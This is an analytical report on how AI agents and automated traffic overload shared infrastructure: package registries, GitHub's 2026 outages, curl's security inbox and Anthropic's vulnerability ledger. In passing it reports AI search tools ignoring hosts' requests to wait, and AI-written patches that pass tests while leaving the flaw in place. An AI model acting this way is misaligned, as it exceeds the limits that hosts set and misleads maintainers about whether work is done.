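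Open VSX is more closely connected to AI than the other two because it supplies extensions to AI code editors such as Cursor, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity. In April 2026 it served more than 300 million downloads a month, and Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX graduates to mature phase* gives a later figure of more than 600 million. But part of that growth must come from people who chose a new editor and installed their usual extensions in it.

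### Rate limits, paid tiers and a missed date

In 2026, Open VSX began replacing its basic limit on heavy use with tiers for different kinds of user, after a period of only observing traffic. It also started selling a guaranteed service. *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) names AWS, Google and Cursor as the first customers. They pay according to the number of requests per second they sustain, and are promised 99.95% availability, which allows about four and a half hours of downtime a year. Individual developers and open-source projects do not pay.

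This resembles Wikimedia's paid service, but Open VSX has a better bargaining position. A company whose editor depends on extensions loses customers when the registry fails, so it has reason to pay for reliability even while the free version stays open.

Maven Central limits downloads and uploads separately. For downloads, it blocks the heaviest few per cent of users and plans to lower the threshold over time. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* explains that the first blocks are short, but repeated overuse can lengthen them to up to 30 days. Sonatype's *Beyond IPs* describes adding up the downloads from all of an organisation's addresses so that companies can't escape a limit by spreading their traffic.

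Sonatype announced the upload limits in June 2026 and planned to enforce them from 11 August. After publishers objected, it moved the date to 1 October and separated the limits from the price of its paid plan (Sonatype, *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro*, 2026). An organisation that exceeds a limit has 30 days before the registry refuses its new releases (Sonatype, *Maven Central Publishing Limits*), so one that first exceeded a limit in October could publish until at least the end of that month. There seem to be no public figures on how many publishers Sonatype has blocked since.

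The limits begin at about 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or seven releases a month, the cutoff for the top 10% of publishers on each measure. Sonatype says this leaves roughly 90% of projects unaffected. That is true of each measure alone, but the three limits together could affect up to 30% if different organisations exceed different limits.

Being in the top 10% is also weak evidence of waste. In an online discussion with Fox, a developer pointed out that a Kotlin library written for many platforms needs a separate file for each, and about 15 platforms are popular. The limits are therefore around ten times tighter for such a library than for a typical Java one. Sonatype has said it will raise limits for legitimate open-source projects like this.

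According to Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026), any company that publishes a package in support of a commercial product must now buy the paid plan, however little it uploads. This may be a reasonable way to raise money from those who profit, but it does little to discourage heavy use, because a company that downloads millions of files and publishes nothing doesn't have to pay.

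Sonatype had avoided charging for downloads because publishers cannot control how popular their packages are. It also worried that high prices would push companies into thousands of separate repositories. Codename One, which makes a toolkit for mobile apps and was far above the limits, finished moving its new releases to its own repository on 28 August 2026, before enforcement began. Maven Central keeps the old versions, but users need an extra setting to get new ones. The move spares Maven Central some uploads but makes the shared collection less complete.

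PyPI has restricted use the least. It promises that basic publishing and installing will stay free permanently, though it is considering rate limits for its heaviest users. In October 2026, it doubled the default upload limits for projects owned by registered companies or community groups, to 200 megabytes per file and 20 gigabytes per project (*Higher limits for organization projects*, 2026).

### Ostrom's conditions

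Sonatype calls Maven Central's situation a tragedy of the commons, after the idea that herders who share a pasture will ruin it because each gains from adding another animal while all of them bear the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that this is not inevitable. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, residents kept their shared pastures in good condition for centuries under a rule that nobody could send more cows up in summer than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found several conditions common to arrangements that lasted. Four of them apply directly to registries:

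| Condition | Open VSX | Maven Central | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known users | Registers heavy users and has basic limits for anonymous ones | Groups addresses by organisation, with some mistakes | Knows its publishers, but anyone can download anonymously |
| Monitoring | Observed traffic before changing limits | Tracks downloads and uploads; publishers can see their own totals | Tracks traffic and spending |
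| Graduated sanctions | Tiered limits | Blocks of up to 30 days for downloaders; warnings and a grace period for publishers | None announced for heavy downloading |
| A say for users | A working group took part in commissioning the limits | Objections changed the plan, but Sonatype decides | A survey on paid agreements |

Identifying users is the hardest condition to meet. Sonatype acknowledges that a developer who downloads little may be blocked because of other people on the same network. Agents could make this more common, since an agent provider may run thousands of customers' agents behind the same few addresses. A limit on the whole group may still be fair in that case, because the provider can install one cache for all its agents, which no individual customer can do.

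Maven Central has the most developed sanctions, and they are close to what Ostrom described, with mild penalties first and severe ones for those who persist. This approach depends on somebody noticing the mild penalties, but Sonatype has found that many organisations do not investigate until the blocks disrupt their work. An unattended build may handle a short block as a temporary fault and retry. An error message that names the cause and the remedy would help only if the agent reports it to a person or can change the build itself.

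Open VSX gives its users the most formal role. Eclipse Foundation's *Solicitation of Bids* shows that the foundation worked with the Open VSX Working Group when it commissioned better rate limits, and the foundation discusses their introduction in public. Sonatype listened to publishers, as the postponement shows, but it also sells Nexus Repository, a caching product it recommends to companies whose downloads it limits. The advice is sound, and the product has a free edition, but a body that represented users might be better placed to decide how strict the limits should be.

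Ostrom's successful commons were mostly small, and their members knew one another and expected to depend on the same resource for years. Registries have millions of users who will never meet. The comparison works better for the heaviest users, who may be few enough to negotiate with and need the registry to keep running. Open VSX has benefited most from this because its largest users are a few well-known editor companies.

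Rate limits would be difficult for PyPI partly for practical reasons. It would have to identify the heaviest downloaders, warn them, handle appeals and correct mistakes with a staff that is already behind on its work. Sonatype itself describes rate limiting as an emergency brake that cannot fix bad incentives. PyPI may do better to raise money from companies first and use it to hire people to run a fair system of limits.

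## GitHub in 2026: coding agents and capacity failures

Automated downloads have cost PyPI and its donors money but have not slowed the service much. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores and tests software projects, is far richer, but it ran out of capacity several times in 2026. One failure, on 17 August, lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and affected developers around the world. GitHub has 225 million users, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*.

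### What a coding agent adds

GitHub keeps each project's files and their history in a repository. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a push uploads one or more commits. A pull request proposes changes for others to review and merge into the project. GitHub also runs a continuous integration service, Actions, and lets other programs use the site through an API.

Caching helps little with most of this work, because every commit and test run is new. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, listed a dozen systems that a single pull request can involve, including search, permissions, notifications and databases.

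Suppose each push starts five test jobs. A programmer who pushes four times a day starts 20 jobs a day, while ten agents that each push once an hour around the clock start 1,200. If the tests take ten minutes and each agent polls the API every ten seconds until its tests finish, the agents also send 14,400 requests a day.

Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion by August, according to the company's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Goodtech's *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026) put them at 7.4 billion by late October. GitHub had started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025, but by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its existing scale. If GitHub's total load grew as fast as commits did between April and October, it would increase thirtyfold in about a year.

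Commit counts probably exaggerate the growth in load, since an agent can make dozens of commits and upload them in one push. Merged pull requests only tripled, from the monthly average of 43 million reported in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) to about 130 million by August 2026. Using data from GitHub, Gergely estimated in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that load rose about 3.5 times over the two years to spring 2026.

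Agents produced more than half of the growth in pull requests between March and September. They started 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40% (EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026)). These figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September.

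People's working hours still seem to determine when load peaks, even though agents can run all night. The overloads of 6, 17 and 26 August all began between 13:28 and 15:22 UTC, when it is afternoon in Europe and morning in the eastern United States.

### The outage of 17 August

The outage began at 13:28 UTC in GitHub's Central US data centre, as traffic reached a new peak. In its root cause analysis, GitHub (2026) traced the failure to a sidecar, a helper program that handles network connections for a larger service. The sidecar had reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's systems should have started more copies, but the rule for doing so tracked only the main service's load.

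Requests then backed up, and four load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, reached their network connection limits. User authentication depended on those load balancers, so the failure also affected services that were otherwise working. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of archive and raw file downloads. GitHub's own systems retried failed requests, which made the overload worse.

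Engineers moved some traffic to Northern Virginia and paused the load-balancing software on all four machines at once, which helped immediately. Most services had recovered by 16:36, and Actions by about 18:03.

Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took until 21:02 to recover. Programs need a token, or temporary pass, from a separate service to use Copilot. Slow replies triggered a hidden bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that could turn one failed token request into many more. Traffic to the token service rose from the normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. To stop the repeated requests, engineers blocked token requests before they reached the service, reduced GitHub's internal retries and let traffic return gradually.

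The same programs were repeating their requests, so the tenfold jump required no new users or agents. The loop kept some Copilot users locked out for almost four and a half hours after most other services had recovered. GitHub said that scraping attacks on its download servers also hampered the recovery.

### How retries outlast a fault

Suppose a token service can do 10,000 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit, and refusing one takes a tenth of a unit. The service normally receives 8,000 new requests a second, and clients retry a failed request every second until it succeeds.

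If the service stops for two seconds, it then faces 24,000 requests at once, of which 16,000 are retries and 8,000 are new. It can answer about 8,400 in the next second, slightly more than the number of new requests, so the backlog clears in about 15 seconds.

If the service stops for three seconds, it faces 32,000 requests. Refusing most of them takes so much work that it can answer only about 7,600 a second, while 8,000 new ones arrive. The backlog therefore keeps growing, even though the original fault is over and the normal load is only 80% of capacity. This happens whenever the service faces more than 28,000 requests a second. At exactly that rate, it spends 8,000 units on answers and 2,000 on refusals, so it answers requests as fast as new ones arrive.

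Three remedies keep the load below that line:

- A retry limit caps the attempts for each request. With three attempts in total, the load cannot exceed 24,000 requests a second, so the service recovers however long it was down.
- A retry budget caps retries as a share of traffic. If retries may equal at most 10% of new requests, the load cannot exceed 8,800, even when every request fails.
- Randomised delays spread retries out. If 24,000 failed requests return at random times over the next minute, they add only 400 a second.

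Limits on retries can fail when several layers of software retry the same request. If an editor, a gateway and an internal service each make three attempts, one request can become 27. Randomised delays only help if the service has spare capacity, so clients usually also wait longer after each failure. A retry budget, which caps retries as a share of traffic, works best for a program that sends many requests, because an agent that sends only one has too little traffic to calculate a share. An agent provider could keep a single budget for all its agents, but this would require more restraint than AI search tools showed when they ignored requests to wait like Wikimedia's.

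After the outage, GitHub began applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between its services, and promised to fix the VS Code bug. It had reason to limit retries earlier, because on 12 August 2025 they overwhelmed the load balancers in front of its search service and up to 75% of searches failed (GitHub (2025)).

### Did agents cause the failures?

Fedorov called the outages of 6 and 17 August capacity failures and wrote that growth "does not excuse" them. He also wrote that no code or configuration change caused either one, which is true only in a narrow sense. The 6 August outage began when a routine deployment briefly took some servers out of use and the rest could not handle the extra load. The scaling rule was already wrong before the 17 August outage, and GitHub called it "misconfigured". Agents had helped use up the spare capacity, but the same traffic might not have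 caused an outage if the rule had been correct.

Growth had a more direct effect on 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's report for that month. A burst of events reached a database already near its limit, and Actions jobs failed or started late for almost three hours. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce incoming work when the system showed strain, so engineers had to limit the work by hand.

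Many other incidents in 2026 had little to do with coding agents:

| Date | What went wrong | Main cause | Part played by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | The site merged 2,092 pull requests incorrectly | Software bug | None apparent |
| 23 April | Errors affected 5–7% of traffic | Faulty system for balancing traffic | GitHub had introduced the system to handle growth |
| 27 April | Up to 65% of some searches failed | Scraping | Direct |
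| 8 June | About 17% of requests from signed-out visitors to some pages failed | Abusive automated traffic | Direct |
| 17 June | Most of Copilot's leading chat models disappeared | Invalid configuration | None apparent |
| 6 August | Actions failed, with recovery taking over 10 hours | Deployment that reduced capacity | Servers were already near their limits |

According to GitHub's report for April 2026, four hours of scraping on 27 April made up 30% of that day's search traffic. If other searches arrived evenly through the day, scrapers sent about 72% of the requests during those hours and raised the load to more than three and a half times its usual level. The requests came from over 600,000 addresses but carried matching information about the sender, which suggests that one operator was evading GitHub's limits. That is closer to what X complained about than to thousands of unrelated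 agents doing ordinary work.

Growth also contributes to failures indirectly, because GitHub has to change its systems to keep up. One such change caused the traffic-balancing fault on 23 April. GitHub also paused its move to Microsoft's Azure cloud for about a month after an incident on 21 May, according to its June 2026 report. Counting only the incidents in which traffic exceeded capacity would therefore understate the effect of growth, though not every mistake made during the expansion can be blamed on agents.

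Gergely argues that GitHub coped worse than other companies because it began planning too late and was slowed by old software and a large organisation. GitLab and Bitbucket, its closest competitors, presumably saw their own loads rise without failing as often, and by mid-2025 Google was already preparing for ten times as much code. The criticism is strong, but the comparison is incomplete without data on the competitors' traffic, since a rival with little agent traffic would look reliable without being better prepared.

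The engineer Kyler Middleton defended GitHub in TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot desktop released amid reliability and pricing concerns* (2026), saying that use had grown 200-fold within six months of the arrival of agents and that nobody could have planned for it. GitHub's own growth figures are all far lower. A fairer defence is that a two-year average understates how suddenly the load rose at the end, and that adding hardware takes time. GitHub filled its data centres until it ran out of electrical power. It raised Azure's share of its load from 12% in May to about 58% in August, and Microsoft reportedly turned to Amazon for more capacity (Okemwa (2026), in *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*).

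But GitHub also found a lot of waste in its own software. In August, it rewrote database queries and eliminated 59,000 seconds of unnecessary work an hour, equivalent to about 16 queries running continuously. It also moved a third of the Actions jobs from one crowded group of machines to spare ones, which cut peak processor use on the cache from 98% to 80%. In the simple queue, that reduction would cut the mean time in the system by 90%. These gains support Gergely's view that better preparation could have prevented some of the failures.

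### A rate limit that delayed everyone

On 9 April, a rate limit meant to protect GitHub from overload disrupted Copilot's coding agent. The agent works through separate installations, and the limit should have slowed only those that sent too many requests. Because of a bug, when one installation reached its limit, GitHub applied the limit to all users. This happened sooner because an update to a client program had tripled or quadrupled the requests to one internal address. A second bug kept the restriction in place after it should have expired.

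About 84% of new agent sessions started late, in four waves. The longest wait was 54 minutes (usually 15 to 40 seconds), and about 22,700 attempts to start work were delayed or failed. Engineers switched off the faulty part of the limit and gave each installation its own credentials, so that GitHub could count each installation's requests separately.

The rate limit should have restricted only heavy users, but a fault made it affect everyone, including people whose agents had sent only one request. A similar fault on 15 September 2025 had made a rate limiter refuse every request it handled, which degraded most Copilot features for 25 minutes (GitHub (2025)).

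Even limits that work as designed are hard to set during an emergency. On 6 August, internal limits were so low that they slowed the recovery, and on 26 August engineers first set limits too high to protect the database fully. Separating groups of users is sometimes safer. In the June incident, signed-out visitors used their own pool of servers, so the flood did not affect people who had signed in, though it did affect some automated builds that downloaded files without signing in.

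### September and October

*GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents for October, up from two in Oleksy's report for September. These reports include only incidents GitHub chooses to describe at length. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026) logs every notice on GitHub's status page, even those about one minor feature or another company's AI model.

| Month in 2026 | Incidents in GitHub's report | Notices logged by Pingoru | Share of hours with an open notice |
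|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 27 | 19% |
| May | 9 | 22 | 5% |
| June | 6 | 24 | 8% |
| July | 8 | 27 | 6% |
| August | 5 | 27 | 10% |
| September | 2 | 14 | 6% |
| October | 8 | 25 | 7% |

GitHub handled about five times as many commits a month in late October as in April, but the hours affected did not rise in proportion, which is good evidence that the new capacity helped. However, the table does not show how many people each incident affected. By GitHub's own count, August had the fewest incidents of any month before September, even though it had two long outages.

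Some of the same weaknesses remained. On 5 October, a network fault at GitHub's cloud provider cut some connections between one data centre and its databases. The service that assigns Actions jobs kept waiting for replies until it ran out of memory (Network Incidents, *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained*, 2026). Its jobs moved to a healthy region, which lacked the capacity for them and began to fail too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's machines did not start within five minutes. Work had overwhelmed the healthy sites in much the same way on 6 August.

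Agents did not cause that network fault, though a heavier load leaves less spare capacity to take over work from a failed region. GitHub attributed delays on October 21 partly to increased load on the system that passes events between its services. On October 22, errors in search results and pull requests decreased after GitHub added capacity.

### When the host sells the agents

GitHub hosts code and also sells coding agents through Copilot, whereas PyPI and Wikimedia mostly receive automated traffic from other organisations' products. GitHub is also a heavy user of Copilot. Three Copilot tools were the most prolific contributors to GitHub's own code, according to a company presentation that TechTarget describes.

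GitHub kept adding agent products while it struggled to handle the load. In June it released a desktop app that can run several agents in parallel, and in October it launched Copilot Fusion (Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*). Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that GitHub had to increase agent traffic exponentially to keep up with competitors, even though that traffic was overloading its systems.

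This gives GitHub more responsibility than a host that only tolerates agents. GitHub invites the traffic, earns money from it, and can see what its agents do and how busy its servers are. It can also make Copilot send fewer requests, and its parent company can correct VS Code, whereas eBay needed a court order to stop Bidder's Edge.

GitHub can be held responsible for the extra load that its own products create and for selling more agents than it has prepared its systems to handle, though it can't fairly be held responsible for every rival's agent. It can plausibly reply that programmers would bring agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others if it stopped selling Copilot. Middleton's warning that strict rate limits would drive people to other platforms is also plausible.

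Competition may not reduce the outages quickly. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer, decided in April to move the Ghostty project off GitHub after a month of almost daily outages that interrupted work. Volk expects few companies to follow, because they would have to replace many tools that depend on GitHub. Most customers therefore continue to experience the outages, including those who never use an agent.

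On 1 June, GitHub began billing for Copilot by usage instead of at a flat rate, which moves some of the cost back to the users who create it. Some developers complained of tenfold increases. But the price depends on how much work the AI model does, which is only loosely related to the load on the rest of GitHub. An agent that runs its model for an hour and makes one commit may cost its user more than one that quickly makes fifty. Someone who uses another company's agent pays nothing for Copilot, even if that agent creates as many commits and searches.

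GitHub can also decide who waits when capacity runs short. After the October outage, it expanded a system that uses customer profiles to decide whose Actions jobs get machines first. If the system put paying customers first, as would be normal for a business, volunteers on open-source projects would wait longest in a shortage that GitHub's own agents had helped to create.

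## Security reports: more findings than maintainers can handle

GitHub could add servers when coding agents used up its capacity, but adding people who can check reports of security flaws is much harder. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, is part of macOS and much other software. Its security team had seven people in 2025. For several days in October 2026, the team received about ten new reports a day, nearly all written with the help of AI. Most described something real, so the team could not ignore them.

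### From finding to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. curl's founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, deal with one:

1. The finder sends a private report through HackerOne, a website for handling such reports.
2. The security team works out whether the flaw exists and could hurt anyone. This takes from a few hours to several days and usually occupies several people.
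3. If the flaw is a vulnerability, the team agrees on its severity with the finder and writes a fix.
4. The team writes a public advisory and gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which companies around the world use to track flaws.
5. The team warns Linux distributors about a week ahead, then publishes the advisory and the fix with curl's next release.

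A fix protects users only after they install the release that contains it. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time organisations take to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

AI has made security flaws much easier to find. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. AI can also draft fixes and advisories, but someone who knows the code still has to check whether they are right.

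### Why better reports can mean a longer backlog

If ten reports arrive each week and a team can handle eight, the backlog grows by two a week. After a year, 104 reports are waiting, and the team takes 13 weeks to reach a new one.

Accuracy doesn't help, because a true report takes more work than a false one. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, dismissing a report takes one hour, and a real vulnerability takes ten:

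| | Poor reports | Better reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 20 | 20 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1 | 3 |
| Hours spent on vulnerabilities | 10 | 30 |
| Hours spent dismissing the rest | 19 | 17 |
| Total hours needed | 29 | 47 |

The team copes with the poor reports but falls seven hours further behind every week with the better ones. After a year it has nine weeks of unfinished work. Dealing with the most dangerous flaws first protects users better but doesn't shorten the backlog.

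Maintainers' attention is a commons because anyone may send a report, and each report takes time that others need. Unlike grazing a shared pasture, reporting a real flaw helps every user of the program, but it still delays the next report, which may describe something worse. The law of trespass to chattels would not help maintainers much, since the majority in *Hamidi* refused to count employees' reading time as damage to Intel's computers.

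### What happened to curl's bug bounty

Until the end of January 2026, anyone who found a vulnerability in curl could claim a reward, called a bug bounty. The programme received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, and was getting three or four a week in 2025. A bounty rewards correct reports without penalising wrong ones, so AI made it worthwhile to submit plausible guesses. According to Stenberg, the flood of junk reports became intense during 2025, and curl stopped paying. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the project's warning to time-wasters: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public". But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good reports made with AI's help.

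curl moved its reports to GitHub at the same time, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the money. From then on the reports were different. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that junk was no longer a problem, although almost every report now used AI. Volume had doubled, and the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%. Many of the others were ordinary bugs or cases of unclear documentation, Stenberg wrote in April, which still take time to check.

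Ending the bounty probably removed some of the junk reports, but it can't explain why good reports increased. Better models are the more likely cause. In Stenberg's informal poll of other developers, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django described the same change, regardless of their projects' reward policies.

By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers rested and went back to neglected code, no emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to keep access to the team.

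The July break is good evidence of how much the reports had burdened the maintainers, but only weak evidence that delay is safe, because nobody can yet tell whether attackers found something that a refused report would have revealed. The relief was also brief. In September, Stenberg cleared the inbox, wrote advisories for thirteen confirmed flaws, and had half a dozen new reports to assess by the end of the week. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities after only six weeks of work, and reports then arrived at about ten a day.

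Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and has kept its private channel for serious ones. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage. Public reports let outsiders share the work, though they don't reduce it. They also give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before the fix ships, which Stenberg accepts because these flaws are "not terrible".

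Many people have told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that a flaw is just as dangerous to users whether a person or an AI found it. Refusing to assign numbers to minor flaws would not work either, because finders can appeal and another body will then issue the number. He does plan to reject more reports about combinations of settings that no real program would use.

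### A record year for vulnerabilities

curl's experience fits the totals. Cisco Talos counted 48,196 CVEs in 2025, or 132 a day. By 9 November 2026, the year's total was already 93,450, according to the security company VulnCheck, and the French technology site Clubic reported that it had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month, more than twice the total for 2025.

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, or 1.4% of the CVEs published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. These numbers imply about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of 2026, or 195 a day, and about 440 a day from July to early November.

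AI's share of the rise is hard to measure. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 CVEs from the first half of the year, about 3%, to discovery with AI. That count is surely too low, because finders don't have to disclose their tools. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, about the same proportion as for other flaws, so the flaws found with AI seem to be neither all trivial nor unusually dangerous.

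Some flaws go unexploited because maintainers fixed them in time, and nobody knows in advance which 1.4% will be exploited. The low share therefore doesn't mean that most of the work of fixing flaws is wasted.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records so that companies can check automatically what they need to patch. In 2025, NIST set aside most records from before 2018, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every new one. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST has not scheduled them for analysis. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, though it leaves companies to do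 more of the work themselves for less prominent software.

### Anthropic's ledger

Few organisations find as many software flaws as Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects its Claude Mythos models to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and records the results in a public ledger. According to its dashboard (Anthropic (2026)), its models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November. A candidate is a suspected flaw that a person may not have checked.

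VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that the ledger marked only 217 of the candidates as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers. VulnCheck called the gap between candidates and fixes a "staggering failure".

That comparison is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 5,087 reported flaws. Maintainers had patched 629 of these, or 12%, while VulnCheck's figures imply 0.6%. The 217 are only the patched flaws labeled "fixed" in the ledger.

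The same difference affects VulnCheck's most striking claim, that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between early September and November. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. The increase from 421 to 629 is 208, almost fourteen times VulnCheck's figure. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the label means that one of Anthropic's findings repeated another.

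VulnCheck is right about the direction, however. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved figures showing that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, it sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some will never need one, because Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those are false or too minor to fix. Patches also take time, but maintainers would still have to work several times as fast to keep up.

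Anthropic says that outside experts confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376, or 17% of the candidates. The experts also judged whether each bug was real, whereas maintainers have to decide whether it endangers anyone. curl joined Anthropic's free scanning service in the autumn and received 45 findings in one file. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November, the team considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the rest just bugs. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. If nearly every flaw is marked urgent, the rating does little to help maintainers decide what to read first.

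Reporting less is also risky, because an attacker with a similar model could find the unreported flaws before they are fixed. Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic admits it is holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, so others do find the same flaws independently.

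The benefits can also be large. In 2026, Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl, where only two of about eighty flaws confirmed in the five years or so before September 2025 had been rated above medium. Companies with paid security staff seem to be using such findings. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The harm arises because AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and it is worst where those people are volunteers.

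### Ways to slow or share the work

A project could ask finders for a deposit and return it if the report proved valid. This would have suited curl in 2025, when the problem was careless guessing, but it suits the current reports badly. With a $50 deposit and a 15% chance of confirmation, a finder would lose $42.50 on average, and curl no longer offers a reward to offset this. A student might therefore not report a real flaw, while Anthropic would have lost $2,000 on its 45 findings, too little to change its plans. Refunding the deposit for every honest report would spare the student this loss but would not reduce the volume of reports.

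Limits based on reputation would let finders with a good record send more reports than newcomers. They would push a company with hundreds of findings to choose the best ones, but would do less about a thousand strangers who each send one report, just as a rate limit does little about a thousand agents that each make one request. Any limit also needs an exception for severe flaws, since a newcomer may have found one. curl has adopted a simpler rule for proposed code changes, which have also multiplied with AI. Each contributor may have only two open at once, whatever their record.

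People who report bugs can also do more of the work themselves. In September, the security company Aisle reported 160 bugs to curl that were not vulnerabilities, many with a proposed fix. The maintainers could work through the list in any order, and one of Aisle's researchers became the fourth most frequent contributor to curl's code in 2026. The maintainers still had to review each change, but they had help from someone who had learned the code and kept contributing.

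An AI-written fix without such a person behind it is less useful. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models rarely closed every route to attack without breaking something else, and some fixes passed the tests while leaving the underlying flaw in place. The six flaws were deliberately difficult, so the results are weak evidence about routine ones, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a report that includes a fix and a passing test may not save the maintainer much time.

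Checking findings before sending them is more dependable. Cornelißen runs a small service that uses AI to search for flaws, verifies each one, and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. The service takes on only what its own staff can check, so it does the work that a mass search leaves to maintainers. Anthropic pays outside firms to check its findings, but has also sent thousands of unchecked ones, many at the projects' request.

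Letting projects control the timing takes little effort and seems to help. By 5 December, Stenberg had put aside 25 new low-severity findings from Anthropic's scanner until after a release due the following Wednesday. This works when the flaws are minor and the partner reporting them can wait, but the 25 findings still need attention afterwards.

Those who run the searches could pay for that attention. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). The credits mostly help people find more flaws. The donations come to about $790 for each of the 5,087 reports, enough for roughly eight hours of work at $100 an hour. That might cover a typical report if the money reached the people who handle it. But it would not quickly produce more maintainers,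 since a new one needs years to learn a program like curl. One member of curl's security team stepped down in October.

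## Experiments on language-model agents sharing limited capacity

curl's maintainers and GitHub's servers had more work than they could handle. Groups of AI agents can also fail when there is nearly enough capacity for everyone, because they crowd into one part of it and leave another part idle. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, most of them from 2026, in which each agent is a separate call to a language model that reads a description of the situation and replies with a choice. Most of these experiments use versions of two games from economics.

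### Two games about crowding

In the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, people decide independently each week whether to go to the bar, and going is worthwhile only if it is not too full. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) gives 60% of capacity as an example of the threshold. A shared forecast turns out wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes. In the economist Brian Arthur's original model, simulated customers used various simple rules to predict attendance from past weeks. Attendance swung widely around the threshold, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026).

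Suppose three people have room for two. Each person who goes earns one point if at most two go and loses one point if all three do, while staying home earns nothing. If exactly two go, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The total is then two points, the highest possible.

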